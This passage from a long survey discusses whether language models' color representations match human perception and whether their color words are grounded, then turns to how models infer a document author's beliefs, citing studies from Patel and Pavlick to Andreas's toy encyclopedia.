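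The researchers write that accuracy was highest where alignment peaked, but in the equal-sized samples, alignment peaked at layer 0 in all three models. A probe can also do well at this task by learning that "green" and "blue" are cool and "red" and "orange" are warm, which requires only that the model represent the words differently.

The paper's main evidence for the link is a correlation of 0.70 between alignment and warm/cool accuracy across the layers of Llama. Its p-value of 0.035 implies that it rests on about nine layers. The researchers computed 120 such correlations for different measures, tasks, models and datasets, and 15 of them (12.5%) were statistically significant. About six would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Alignment and accuracy may be connected, but a correlation of 0.70 is not typical, and nobody tested whether changing the geometry changes accuracy.

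### Vomit Milkshake and NYC Taxis

The same three researchers had already studied looser color language in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*. They collected 953,522 English color names, including "Vomit Milkshake", "NYC Taxis" and "True Form of Sadness", and tested three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5. The match with color space was low overall and weakened as the names became more subjective. FastText was again a strong baseline.

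Whether a name contained a color word made little difference here. With BERT's vectors, a linear map from names to colors scored 0.401 for names with a color word and 0.381 for names without one. The 2026 study found a three- to fourfold gap, but it used CKA, which compares whole similarity tables and learns nothing from examples. A linear map can learn from its training examples that names containing "banana" are usually yellow, even without a color word.

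The models did better when asked to compare colors. After seeing some completed examples, they filled in the missing word in sentences such as "Rotten meat red is ___ than Ripe red pepper", where the expected answer was "darker". There were 81 possible comparatives. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the expected word, so a model gets 1 for ranking it first and 0.5 for ranking it second. Scores ran from 0.68 to 0.88 on a sample of yellows named after taxis, bananas and the sun. On other samples, they hardly depended on how subjective the names were.

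This result is promising, though a model could score fairly well by always favoring common comparatives such as "darker". It is also an early case of a model's answers about color looking better than the arrangement of its hidden states, a pattern that later studies found on a larger scale.

### Asking a model how similar two colors are

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colors, sounds and tastes from 0 to 1. They gave the colors as hex codes, which web pages use to specify amounts of red, green and blue (#FF0000 is pure red). Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the researchers averaged ten answers per pair.

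| Sense or quality | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Color | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The consonant score is better than it looks, because two halves of the human group correlated with each other at only 0.63 on consonants, compared with 0.95 on pitch.

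The color ratings covered 14 pure colors of the spectrum and came from an older published study, so the models might have seen them in training. Memorization probably doesn't fully explain the match, because GPT-4 also did well on the pitch and consonant ratings, which were new.

A model could also convert two hex codes into coordinates and compute a distance. To check this, Marjieh and colleagues replaced the codes with color names such as "amber" and "lawn green". GPT-4's correlation fell only from 0.84 to 0.79, so the exact codes help a little. With pictures of the colors, the correlation was 0.77. When they replaced each color with a list of words that people associated with it, the correlation was still 0.53.

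GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 learned from text, while GPT-4 also learned from images, so GPT-4's results can't show what text alone teaches. Marjieh and colleagues still credit its improvement mainly to text, because its lead over the other models was about the same for color (0.15) as for pitch (0.16), even though photographs should help much more with color. This argument is reasonable but doesn't rule out some help from images. The safest evidence about text alone is the weaker result that all the models' color ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.6.

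### Matching colors without their names

A correlation assumes that one already knows which color in one table corresponds to which color in the other. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used a harder test, in which a program has to work out the correspondence from the similarities alone. They took ratings of 93 colors from 426 people with typical color vision and 257 with red-green color blindness, then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs from their hex codes. The test works like this:

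1. Remove the color names from the people's table and the model's table.
2. Propose a matching between the colors in one table and those in the other.
3. For each pair of colors, compare the people's rating with the model's rating of the matched pair. Square the difference and add up the squares.
4. Adjust the matching to make the total smaller. Repeat from many random starting points and keep the matching with the smallest total.
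5. Restore the names and count how many colors ended up matched with themselves.

Suppose people rate the difference between red and orange as 1, red and blue as 6, and orange and blue as 7. A model rates the difference between unnamed colors X and Y as 6, X and Z as 2, and Y and Z as 7. The best matching pairs red with X, blue with Y and orange with Z, and its squared errors add up to (1 − 2)² + 0 + 0 = 1. Swapping red and orange would raise the total to 3.

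With 93 colors there are far too many matchings to try them all. The program therefore works with partial matches, in which Γᵢₖ is the weight it gives to color *i* in the people's table being color *k* in the model's. It looks for the weights that minimize

Σ (*Dᵢⱼ* − *D′ₖₗ*)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where *D* and *D′* are the two tables of differences, scaled to the same range. The minimum is called the Gromov-Wasserstein distance.

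The results, compared with people who have typical color vision, were:

| Source of the other table | Correlation | Colors matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB (amounts of red, green and blue) | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green color blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Using only similarity ratings, without color names, the program correctly matched 85 of GPT-4's 93 colors to people's (91%, compared with 1.1% by guessing). CIELAB and RGB failed the same test, so Kawakita and colleagues argue that GPT-4 wasn't simply computing distances in one of those color spaces.

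The low scores are harder to interpret. If colors were spaced evenly around a perfect wheel, two people's tables could be identical, with a correlation of 1, and the program still couldn't tell which matching was right, because one wheel could be turned to any position and fit equally well. The program can find the right matching only because real color ratings are uneven, and a small change in the unevenness can shift every color to its neighbor. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a good approximate match, though a high score is strong evidence of a detailed one. GPT-3.5's errors are consistent with an approximate match, since the program often matched a color with a similar one.

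GPT-3.5 is again better evidence than GPT-4 of what a model can learn from text. When Kawakita and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of the colors instead of codes, the vision version of GPT-4 produced a slightly lower match. GPT-4 therefore doesn't need pictures of the colors when it answers, but it may have needed pictures in training.

### Why answers can match people better than hidden states do

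GPT-4's ratings seem far closer to human perception than the hidden states of any model are to CIELAB. But the two kinds of study differ in many ways. GPT-4 is much more capable than the models whose hidden states Loyola and colleagues examined. It also received exact hex codes, while those models received descriptions like "dull teal", which cover a range of colors. And in Kawakita and colleagues' data, people's ratings correlate at only 0.71 with CIELAB, so a model whose hidden states mirrored human judgment would still match CIELAB imperfectly.

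There is also a reason to expect a gap between vector comparisons and a single model's answers. Comparing whole vectors includes information besides color, whereas the question "How similar are these two colors?" specifies which information to use. A model could therefore judge color similarity well even if its vectors are organized mainly by something else.

The model may not need a stored arrangement of colors to give human-like ratings. Text contains descriptions of color wheels, explanations of how orange relates to red and yellow, and instructions for converting color codes. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its color ratings, it often mentioned hue, brightness and saturation. These explanations may not describe how the model reached its ratings, but they show that it has the vocabulary to work them out. Human-like ratings are then evidence that the model can use what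 it knows about color, but weaker evidence of how its hidden states are arranged.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask a model for ratings and read its hidden states for the same colors. Kawakita and colleagues couldn't do this because OpenAI did not give researchers access to GPT-4's hidden states. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) sets out a suitable method for words in general, which is to build one similarity table from a model's answers in word-association tasks and another from its hidden states, then compare them layer by layer.

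*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compared language models with people's judgments of how similar words are, and found that only the largest models' answers matched those judgments as well as their hidden states did. A small model's hidden states may capture how similar words are even when it answers questions about them poorly. Whether answers match people better than hidden states do, as in the color studies, may therefore depend on using a large model such as GPT-4.

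### Models that have seen colors

Many current models accept images as well as text, so researchers can show them the colors directly. In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed eight models three patches, A, B and C, and asked whether A differed more from B or from C. They determined the correct answer using a refined version of CIELAB distance. Guessing would get 12 of the 24 questions right on average. GPT-5.4 got 22 right, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 21 each, and four open models from the Qwen family got 18 or 19. These were the leading companies' models as of April 2026, and newer ones may do better. The models judged color differences fairly well, but the test had only 24 questions and no human scores, so it doesn't show whether they do as well as people.

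The same models did much worse at naming colors, and the best one agreed with the reference name for only three patches in eight. But a formula chose the reference names, and nearly every model disagreed with the reference on the yellow patch, so some of the mismatches may be due to errors in the reference.

*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that older vision-language models show good agreement with people on typical examples of colors such as red and blue, but large differences on less typical shades. Changing the language model inside a system changed the color names it gave, independently of how well the system processed images. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 models that learn to match pictures with captions, using the colors people associate with 100 words. Many had errors well above the human level.

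These models also appear to arrange colors partly by name, even when the input is an image of the color. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states for different hues formed a ring, as on a color wheel, but the hues people call "green" were bunched together.

Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared eleven image-processing networks with a model of human color categories built from a survey of 2,496 people. In the networks trained on captioned pictures, the match started high and declined in deeper layers, much as in Loyola and colleagues' text models. Two networks trained without any words, by filling in hidden parts of pictures, matched best, scoring about 0.67 against 0.44 to 0.58 for the rest. This may be because filling in a picture requires the exact color of each part, while matching a caption often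 doesn't, but the networks also differed in training data and other respects.

Models trained with language can match people better by other measures. Igali and Shamoi cite Wickramanayaka and Oizumi's 2025 comparison of sixteen networks, in which CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, came closest to the fine structure of people's color similarity judgments. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) applied the name-free matching test to 1,854 everyday objects. The best CLIP models matched about 20% of the objects correctly, while networks trained on pictures without labels or captions did no better than chance. People may judge similarity partly by what things are called, which would give an advantage to models that learned the names.

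*Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of whether pictures help. It compares models' answers with people's on how strongly each of 71 colors goes with each of 70 concepts, from "carrot" to "justice". GPT-4 reached an average correlation of 0.71 with people's answers from hex codes with the simplest prompt, and its vision version reached 0.80 when given both the code and a picture of the color. Two halves of the human group correlated at 0.93.

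Since OpenAI hasn't published how the two versions of GPT-4 differ, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the test on two small open models of the same size and family, Qwen-3 and Qwen-3-VL. The text-only model scored 0.39 and the vision-language model 0.50. The researchers attribute the difference to the combination of text and images. But Qwen-3-VL was also shown pictures of the colors during the test, so its higher score may come from those pictures rather than from the images it was trained on.

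## Whether matching structure connects color words to colors

Similarity structure is the pattern of which items are close together and which are far apart. It is like a map without place names or a compass, which shows how far apart the towns are but not which dot is Paris. A model's color words could have exactly the same similarity structure as human color perception and still lack grounding, because nothing would connect the words to the colors themselves.

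Researchers also use "grounding" for other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five uses:

- Referential grounding connects a word or internal state to the thing it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to stored sights, sounds or movements.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, as "bachelor" is connected to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do to settle on a shared meaning.
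- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts.

They argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because the other four kinds connect them to other representations. The match between a model's color words and human perception is a fact about relations among words, so on its own it is evidence of relational grounding.

### The argument that text cannot teach meaning

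Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that a model can't learn meaning from text alone. In outline:

1. A language model's training data contain only form, which is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information for a learner to work out that relation.
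4. A model trained only on form therefore cannot learn meaning.

They describe meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, the purpose a speaker can use the expression for. Understanding "Open the window!" means working out from the words that the speaker wants the window open, and both the wish and the window are outside language.

Premise 3 is the controversial one, and Bender and Koller support it with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. The octopus manages small talk, but it fails when the other speaker asks for help building a weapon from sticks to fight off a bear, because it has no idea what sticks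 or bears are. When Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with a similar plea, it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

Current models often give plausible answers to such questions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, so the octopus might never be detected. This weakens the thought experiment as a prediction about behavior. Bender and Koller also claim that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects, however well it used the word, and plausible answers don't refute that claim. The equivalent test for color is whether a model that has only read about colors can pick out the color a word names.

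### Naming colors in a rotated world

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, ran a version of this test. Their models couldn't see, so the researchers represented each of 367 named colors as an RGB code, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255. A prompt listed the codes and names of 63 colors: three primary colors, three secondary colors and 57 others close to one of those six, such as shades of red. The model then had to name a color from elsewhere in the space, such as navy blue, given only its code. The researchers repeated this with the 57 examples clustered around each of the six colors in turn and averaged the results.

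Web pages contain many tables of color codes, so a model might simply remember the answer. To control for this, the researchers also tested "rotated worlds", in which they turned the whole set of colors around an axis by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. For example, one quarter turn changes every code (*R*, *G*, *B*) into (255 − *G*, *R*, *B*):

| Name | True code | Rotated code | What the rotated code looks like |
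|---|---|---|---|
| red | (255, 0, 0) | (255, 255, 0) | yellow |
| dark red | (139, 0, 0) | (255, 139, 0) | orange |
| blue | (0, 0, 255) | (255, 0, 255) | magenta |
| green | (0, 255, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | black |

Every name now has the wrong code, but the distances between the names' codes are the same as before. Red and dark red are 116 units apart in both the true and rotated worlds, and red and blue are 361 apart. In the third condition, the random world, the researchers assigned the names to codes arbitrarily, which scrambled the distances too. A memorized table of codes would help only in the true world, while knowledge of how the colors relate would help equally in the true and rotated worlds but not in the random one.

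The table gives top-3 accuracy, the share of codes for which the right name was among the model's three most probable answers:

| Model | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 (774 million) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 (355 million) | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

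GPT-3 did as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, and much worse in the random world. With compass directions instead of colors, its scores were 0.60, 0.61 and 0.09. The smaller models did little better in the true world than in the random one, and many of their answers weren't the right kind of word. The smallest model gave the right kind 53% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-3.

GPT-3's mistakes were often reasonable, such as calling dark red "wine". On average, the color it named was 96 units from the correct one, compared with 175 units for a color name picked at random.

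The scoring was lenient because an answer counted as correct if it was any part of the right name, such as "red" for "deep tuscan red". When Patel and Pavlick required the exact name, GPT-3's scores fell to 0.26 in the true world, 0.25 in the rotated worlds and 0.10 in the random world. The pattern is the same, but GPT-3 missed about three-quarters of the names even in the true and rotated worlds.

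Lenient scoring also allows a shortcut. Every prompt included the code for blue. Given the code for dark blue, a model could find the closest code on the list and answer with its name, "blue", which counts as correct. The shortcut works equally well in the true and rotated worlds, because both preserve distances, and it usually fails in the random world. It would produce the pattern in the table without any knowledge of color words.

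The exact scores are better evidence, because the right name wasn't in the prompt. But most of the 367 names combine a color word with a modifier, and 43 of them contain "dark". A model could learn from "red" and "dark red" how "dark" changes a color code, then produce "dark blue" by analogy. Producing "violet" after a list of reds is stronger evidence, because the model has to recall the word from its training and match it to the right code. The published scores combine both kinds of name, so it is unclear how much of GPT-3's success came from names like "violet".

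### What the rotated worlds rule out

A look-up table is a list of inputs with an output stored for each. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, can't give the answer to 13 × 12. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the rotated worlds to argue that language models are not just enormous look-up tables. GPT-3 is unlikely to have seen the rotated codes in training, so it probably didn't look up their names. Yetman concludes that the model had learned a representation of the structure of color space and used it to work out where new names belong.

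The argument is sound as a reply to the claim that GPT-3 relied on a memorized table of color codes. GPT-3 had memorized little of such a table, since it produced the right name only 7.3% of the time when given a code and no examples. This may be why it did no better in the true world than in the rotated ones. The 34% figure comes from the lenient scoring, not the strict scoring that Yetman suggests may have made it artificially low.

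Some critics suggest that language models retrieve answers approximately, by finding stored examples that resemble the input. For example, a translation program that has stored "kitten" could handle "kitty" because the spellings are similar. Yetman replies that a system that sorts inputs by their features already represents those features. If so, a model that named colors by finding the nearest code in the prompt would also count as having representations, but these would be representations of codes, which the model could form without knowing anything about color. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether models represent the world or only features of text.

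Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, draw a stronger conclusion. They defend conceptual role theory, on which a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. In their example, a postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online. It would still be a stamp if someone paid for it and used it to have a letter delivered, so anyone who knows how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery knows most of what the word means. On this view, a model's color words already have part of their meaning if they stand in the right relations to one another. Piantadosi and Hill cite the original color study and GPT-3's color naming as evidence that the words do.

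They also reject premise 3 of Bender and Koller's argument. People's concepts shape what people write, so a learner can infer the concepts from the writing, much as a physicist can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. The octopus would then know a good deal about coconuts, though not what they look like.

Color is a hard case for this theory because the look of red seems to be most of what "red" is about, whereas a stamp's appearance hardly matters to what it is. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for only some concepts. If it matters for any concept, it presumably matters for red, and a model with only the relations would be missing a large part of the meaning.

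### The inverted spectrum and Newman's objection

The rotated worlds can also be evidence against grounding. GPT-3 did just as well when "red" was paired with the wrong codes, so the relations it relied on fit several ways of assigning the words to colors. Because they fit more than one assignment, these relations can't be what makes "red" refer to red.

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about people since John Locke raised it in the 17th century. In *Spectrum inversion*, Ross calls the two people in the standard example Invert and Nonvert. When Nonvert experiences red, Invert experiences what Nonvert would call green, and vice versa. Both learned as children to call ripe tomatoes "red" and limes "green", and both find orange more like red than like blue. If color space is symmetrical enough, nothing they say or do will reveal the difference.

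Invert and Nonvert use "red" for the same things but have different color experiences. This inverted spectrum case suggests that similarity structure doesn't determine what a color looks like to someone. The rotated worlds change which color the word names, which suggests that similarity structure doesn't determine which color a word refers to either.

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman made a more general objection to arguments from structure. He was responding to Bertrand Russell, who had held that we can learn only the structure of the physical world from science. If there is no limit on the relations we may define, we can find any structure in any set with enough objects, so we learn almost nothing about a set from the fact that it has a particular structure. For example, given any three objects, such as a spoon, a hat and a key, we can define a relation called "near" that holds between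 the spoon and the hat but not between either of them and the key. The three objects then have the same structure as red, orange and blue.

This objection doesn't make the color findings trivial. Nobody invented CIELAB distance or people's similarity ratings to fit a language model, and the match with BERT disappeared when researchers shuffled the colors. But the researchers chose to compare BERT with colors. Musical notes can be arranged in a circle, as hues can, because notes an octave apart sound alike. A ring of hidden states might match the notes as well as it matches the hues, so its shape alone doesn't make it about hues.

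The rotated worlds don't show that GPT-3 lacked information about the usual meanings of color words, though. It had 63 examples of the new usage in its prompt and followed them, which shows only that it could learn another way of using the words. A person can likewise play a game in which "red" means yellow without forgetting what red is. Writing also connects "red" with blood, ripe tomatoes and light with a wavelength of around 700 nanometers. If someone rotated the color words and left everything else alone, these connections would be wrong. Patel and Pavlick's prompts contained only codes and names, so they couldn't test this.

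Newman could reply that we can reassign "tomato" and "blood" too. We can, but the more connections there are, the harder it is to find another set of real things, with real relations between them, that fits the whole structure. So a structure made of color words alone is much easier to reinterpret than one that includes everything people write about color.

### Color space is lopsided

The inverted spectrum requires a color space that keeps the same structure after a flip or a turn. The RGB codes form a cube, which a quarter turn maps onto itself, but the space of colors as people see them is much less regular. The most saturated yellow is light and the most saturated blue is dark, so a person who saw yellow and blue swapped should disagree with everyone else about which is lighter. *Neural origins of hue asymmetries* (Macyczko, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes another irregularity,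 that hue changes faster around yellowish directions than elsewhere.

The psychologist Stephen Palmer examined these symmetries in *Color, consciousness, and the isomorphism constraint* (1999) and concluded that simply reversing the rainbow would be detectable. Three other transformations might not be, depending on which color categories matter. MacLaury went further in *Asymmetry among Hering primaries thwarts the Inverted spectrum argument* (1999), arguing that the purest examples of the basic hues differ in lightness. Swapping red with green, or yellow with blue, would therefore change which Munsell chips people pick as the best examples.

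Critics gave two replies. *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999) points out that many other transformations remain possible, and that the irregularities are accidents of human vision. Functionalism, the view that an experience's role makes it the experience it is, is a general theory and can't depend on such accidents. *The scrambling theorem* offers a proof that any one-to-one reshuffling of color experiences is logically possible, whatever the symmetries of the space. The idea is close to Newman's, since after reshuffling the colors, we can reshuffle the relations between them to match.

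For language models, it is enough for color space to be lopsided by an accident of human vision, because people wrote the training text and their writing may reflect that lopsidedness. A model that learned it could then, in principle, have only one good way to match its color words to colors.

Kawakita and colleagues' method of matching colors without using their names tests this idea. It worked for most of GPT-4's colors but few of GPT-3.5's, and only GPT-3.5 had learned from text alone. Lopsidedness in the color structure can therefore be enough to identify which color is which, but there is little evidence that a text-only model has learned enough of this lopsidedness.

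### Mapping pictures onto words

If structure leaves several matchings open, a few labeled examples might be enough to choose between them. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, tested this on thousands of everyday concepts. They took 14 language models and 14 vision models, which had learned separately, and tried to turn the vision models' vectors so that they would line up with the language models' vectors:

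1. Represent each concept in the vision model by averaging its vectors for many pictures of that concept.
2. Represent each word in the language model by averaging its hidden states over sentences from Wikipedia.
3. On 70% of the concepts, find the rotation (or reflection) that brings the picture vectors closest to the vectors of their names.
4. Apply it to the other 30%, and see which words each picture vector lands near.

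Step 3 finds the matrix *R* that minimizes ‖*RA* − *B*‖, where *A* holds the picture vectors and *B* the word vectors. *R* can rotate or reflect the picture vectors but not stretch them, so the distances between them stay the same. A good result therefore means that the two models already had similar structures.

With the best pair of models, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidate words for 64% of the concepts. It was among the 10 nearest for about a third, and the very nearest for about one in twenty. Random guessing would put the right word in the top 100 0.15% of the time. Matching words to pictures by the words' length and frequency reached 0.6%. Results improved steadily as the language models got larger.

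Li and colleagues argue that the two kinds of model learned from separate data, so the similarity must come from the world that both describe. This is largely right, but people also influenced the picture side of the comparison. People had sorted the pictures into named categories before anyone averaged them, and the vision models that did best had learned to classify objects by human labels. Models trained only to fill in missing parts of pictures are the stronger evidence, and they did somewhat worse but still far better than chance.

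These results bear on another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a system learns from a large collection of text and a large collection of photos, with nothing connecting the two. It then has to answer a question such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller argue that it would fail. Li and colleagues reply that this argument does not hold if text and pictures can be aligned with few or no labels.

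As few as 297 labeled pairs were enough to beat the baseline clearly. But every method tested for aligning words with pictures without labels failed, and the thought experiment is about a system with no labels. These methods could recover from a partly wrong starting point, so a better search might succeed. The results so far show that text contains most of the structure needed to connect words with pictures, and that a few hundred examples can supply much of the rest.

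### What else reference might require

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the connection between words and colors or pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what would make a model's internal state refer to something without such help. Drawing on theories of how brain states represent things, they set two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, and evolution or learning must have selected it because it carries that information. Edge detectors in the visual system meet both conditions. These cells respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because detecting edges was useful. The second condition also explains how a state can be wrong. An edge detector that fires when there is no edge is not doing what it was selected to do.

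Language models can meet the first condition indirectly. People see red things and write about them, so their text carries information about red things, and a model that learns from the text can carry it too. Similarly, most people have never encountered enriched uranium but can talk about it because others have. The comparison is imperfect because someone who learns about uranium from books has handled other metals and can relate uranium to them, while a text-only model has no such experience to build on.

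For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Human raters compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If raters prefer "Ripe tomatoes are red" to "Ripe tomatoes are blue" because of what tomatoes are like, training selects internal states that carry information about the color of tomatoes. But raters reward what they believe, so a state that tracked only what people say about tomatoes would earn the same reward. It isn't obvious which kind of state training selects.

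They argue more tentatively that next-word prediction can sometimes be enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its internal states recorded which player held each square, and changing those states changed its predictions accordingly. The argument is weaker for ordinary writing, which lacks Othello's strict rules. The models in the original color study were never trained with raters, so only this more tentative argument could apply to them.

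Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention GPT-3's color naming as a task in which success depends on what the world is like. The rotated worlds count against this, because GPT-3's answers there counted as correct when they followed the researchers' false labels. Success therefore depended on the labels in the prompt rather than the colors.

They imagine an untrained model that happens, by chance, to have exactly the same parameters as a trained one. The two models would have identical hidden states and give identical answers, but on their account only the trained one would refer to anything, because only it has a history of selection. If that is correct, no measurement of a model's color geometry can show that its color words refer to colors, because the untrained model would give the same result.

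Philosophers still disagree about this account. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts that referential grounding is the kind that matters but considers the problem unsolved. In a 2026 post looking back on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves raise the possibility that models have content that doesn't match human concepts. A state that we label "red" might then track something that helps predict text but only partly overlaps with the color.

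### Blind people and Mary

People born blind learn about color mainly from what others say. Many know that orange is more like red than like blue. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2021 that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow, but that the two groups reasoned about color in similar ways. For example, both thought two bananas were more likely than two cars to be the same color.

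Blind people also refer to colors. If a blind customer orders a red shirt and the shop sends a green one, the shop has made a mistake, even if the customer never finds out. Similarity structure can't connect the customer's word to red, since the customer has never seen a color to match it with. The connection comes from other people, who can see red and use the same word. So even if structure alone can't determine what "red" refers to, sharing the word with people who see colors can, and a text-only model might share it too.

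Conceptual role theory fits the case of blind people well, because they know most of what "red" is connected with and lack only the look of it. The case is also consistent with Bender and Koller's argument, because blind people don't learn from form alone. They talk with people whose purposes they can often guess, hold the same tomatoes as those people, and can ask which shirt is red. A model learning from text can do none of this. The case does show that a learner doesn't need direct contact with colors if it has the right contact with people who see them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that reading what those people wrote can be enough, but Bender and Koller disagree.

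In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson described a different case, in which a scientist named Mary knows every physical fact about color vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. One day she leaves and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson argued that she learns what it is like to see red, and that the physical facts therefore leave something out. He later abandoned that conclusion, but many people still share the intuition that Mary learns something.

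Mary could refer to red before she left the room. With an instrument that measures wavelengths, she could have sorted red tomatoes from green ones. Her word "red" was already connected to the color, but she had never experienced red. Even a model with perfect color geometry and fully grounded color words might lack that experience too, so neither the geometry nor the grounding would show that it knows what red looks like.

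Mary might also need help matching words to colors when she first sees them. If someone showed her unlabeled red and green patches, she would have to work out which was which from the asymmetry of color space, or ask for a few labels. Li and colleagues' system needed labels for the same reason.

A text-only model has less to work with than Mary, who has seen shapes and shades of gray and can handle her instruments. But if an engineer connected the model to a device that reports wavelengths as text, it could sort tomatoes as Mary does, using what it has read about which wavelengths are red. Its knowledge for picking out red things would come entirely from writing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that text can't teach a learner what "red" refers to. Bender and Koller could answer that the device supplied the missing connection between the word and the color. Coelho Mollo and Millière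 could answer that the word may already have referred to red, and that the device only gave the model a way to act on that.

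## Inferring what the author of a text believes

The other finding on Bowman's list was that language models can infer what a document's author knows or believes. It is easy to confuse an author's beliefs with several other things. Suppose a short story begins:

*In 2090, Australia moved its capital from Sydney to Perth. Tom misheard the news and flew to Brisbane to see the new parliament.*

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" now has four answers:

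- In the story, the capital is Perth.
- Tom, a character, believes that it is Brisbane.
- The author probably believes that the real capital today is Sydney, since the story moves it from there.
- A language model that someone asks directly will answer Canberra, which is correct and is what the model itself treats as true.

To continue the story well, a model has to distinguish these. Tom will ask a taxi driver in Brisbane to take him to the parliament, and the driver will explain that it is in Perth. If the author adds a note about the real Australia, it will probably mention Sydney. Bowman's claim is about beliefs like the author's, but tests with story characters examine beliefs like Tom's.

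### Andreas's two claims

Bowman's source, *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), makes two claims about the models of the time. The first, C1, is that a model predicting the next token sometimes infers a partial, approximate representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author, and of other people in the text. The second, C2, is that these representations influence what the model writes, much as people's beliefs and aims influence what they write. C1 could be true without C2, because a model can represent something and not use it. An author model is a model's internal estimate of the beliefs and aims of whoever wrote the text.

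In one of Andreas's examples, GPT-3 continued a text about Pat, who is watching a demonstration in which someone drops a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the text described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat predicted they would fall at the same rate. When the text said Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first and then explained why this was wrong, keeping Pat's belief separate from the facts.

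Training rewards this kind of inference because authors disagree with one another but are fairly consistent within a document. The start of a document is therefore evidence about its author that helps to predict the rest. Andreas gives the example of a text arguing that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, so a model that relied on what people usually write about rutabagas would predict the next sentence badly. It would do better to estimate what else such an author is likely to believe.

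### A toy encyclopedia

Andreas demonstrated both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and lists ten statements that the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small neural network to predict them, without any information about who wrote each one.

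If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, half of all the statements in the encyclopedia come from set A. A network that didn't try to identify the author would therefore give the next statement a 50% probability of coming from A, whatever the article had said so far.

Now suppose an article begins with five statements from A. A B-type author can't have written it. An A-type author always begins this way, while an O-type author does so only once in 2⁵ = 32 articles. The odds are therefore 32 to 1 that the author is A-type, and the probability that the next statement comes from A is

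32/33 × 1 + 1/33 × 1/2 ≈ 0.985

The network learned to make this inference. From its hidden state at the fifth token, a linear probe identified the author's type with 98% accuracy in new articles. If each token is one statement, even a perfect reader would be wrong about 2% of the time, because O-type authors write a third of the articles and one in 16 of their articles begins with five statements from the same set.

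To test C2, Andreas set the network's initial hidden state to its average state for A-type articles. The network then produced A-type statements 89% of the time, and the rest of its output fitted an O-type author. Without this intervention, 31% of its articles fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author, close to the mix in the training data.

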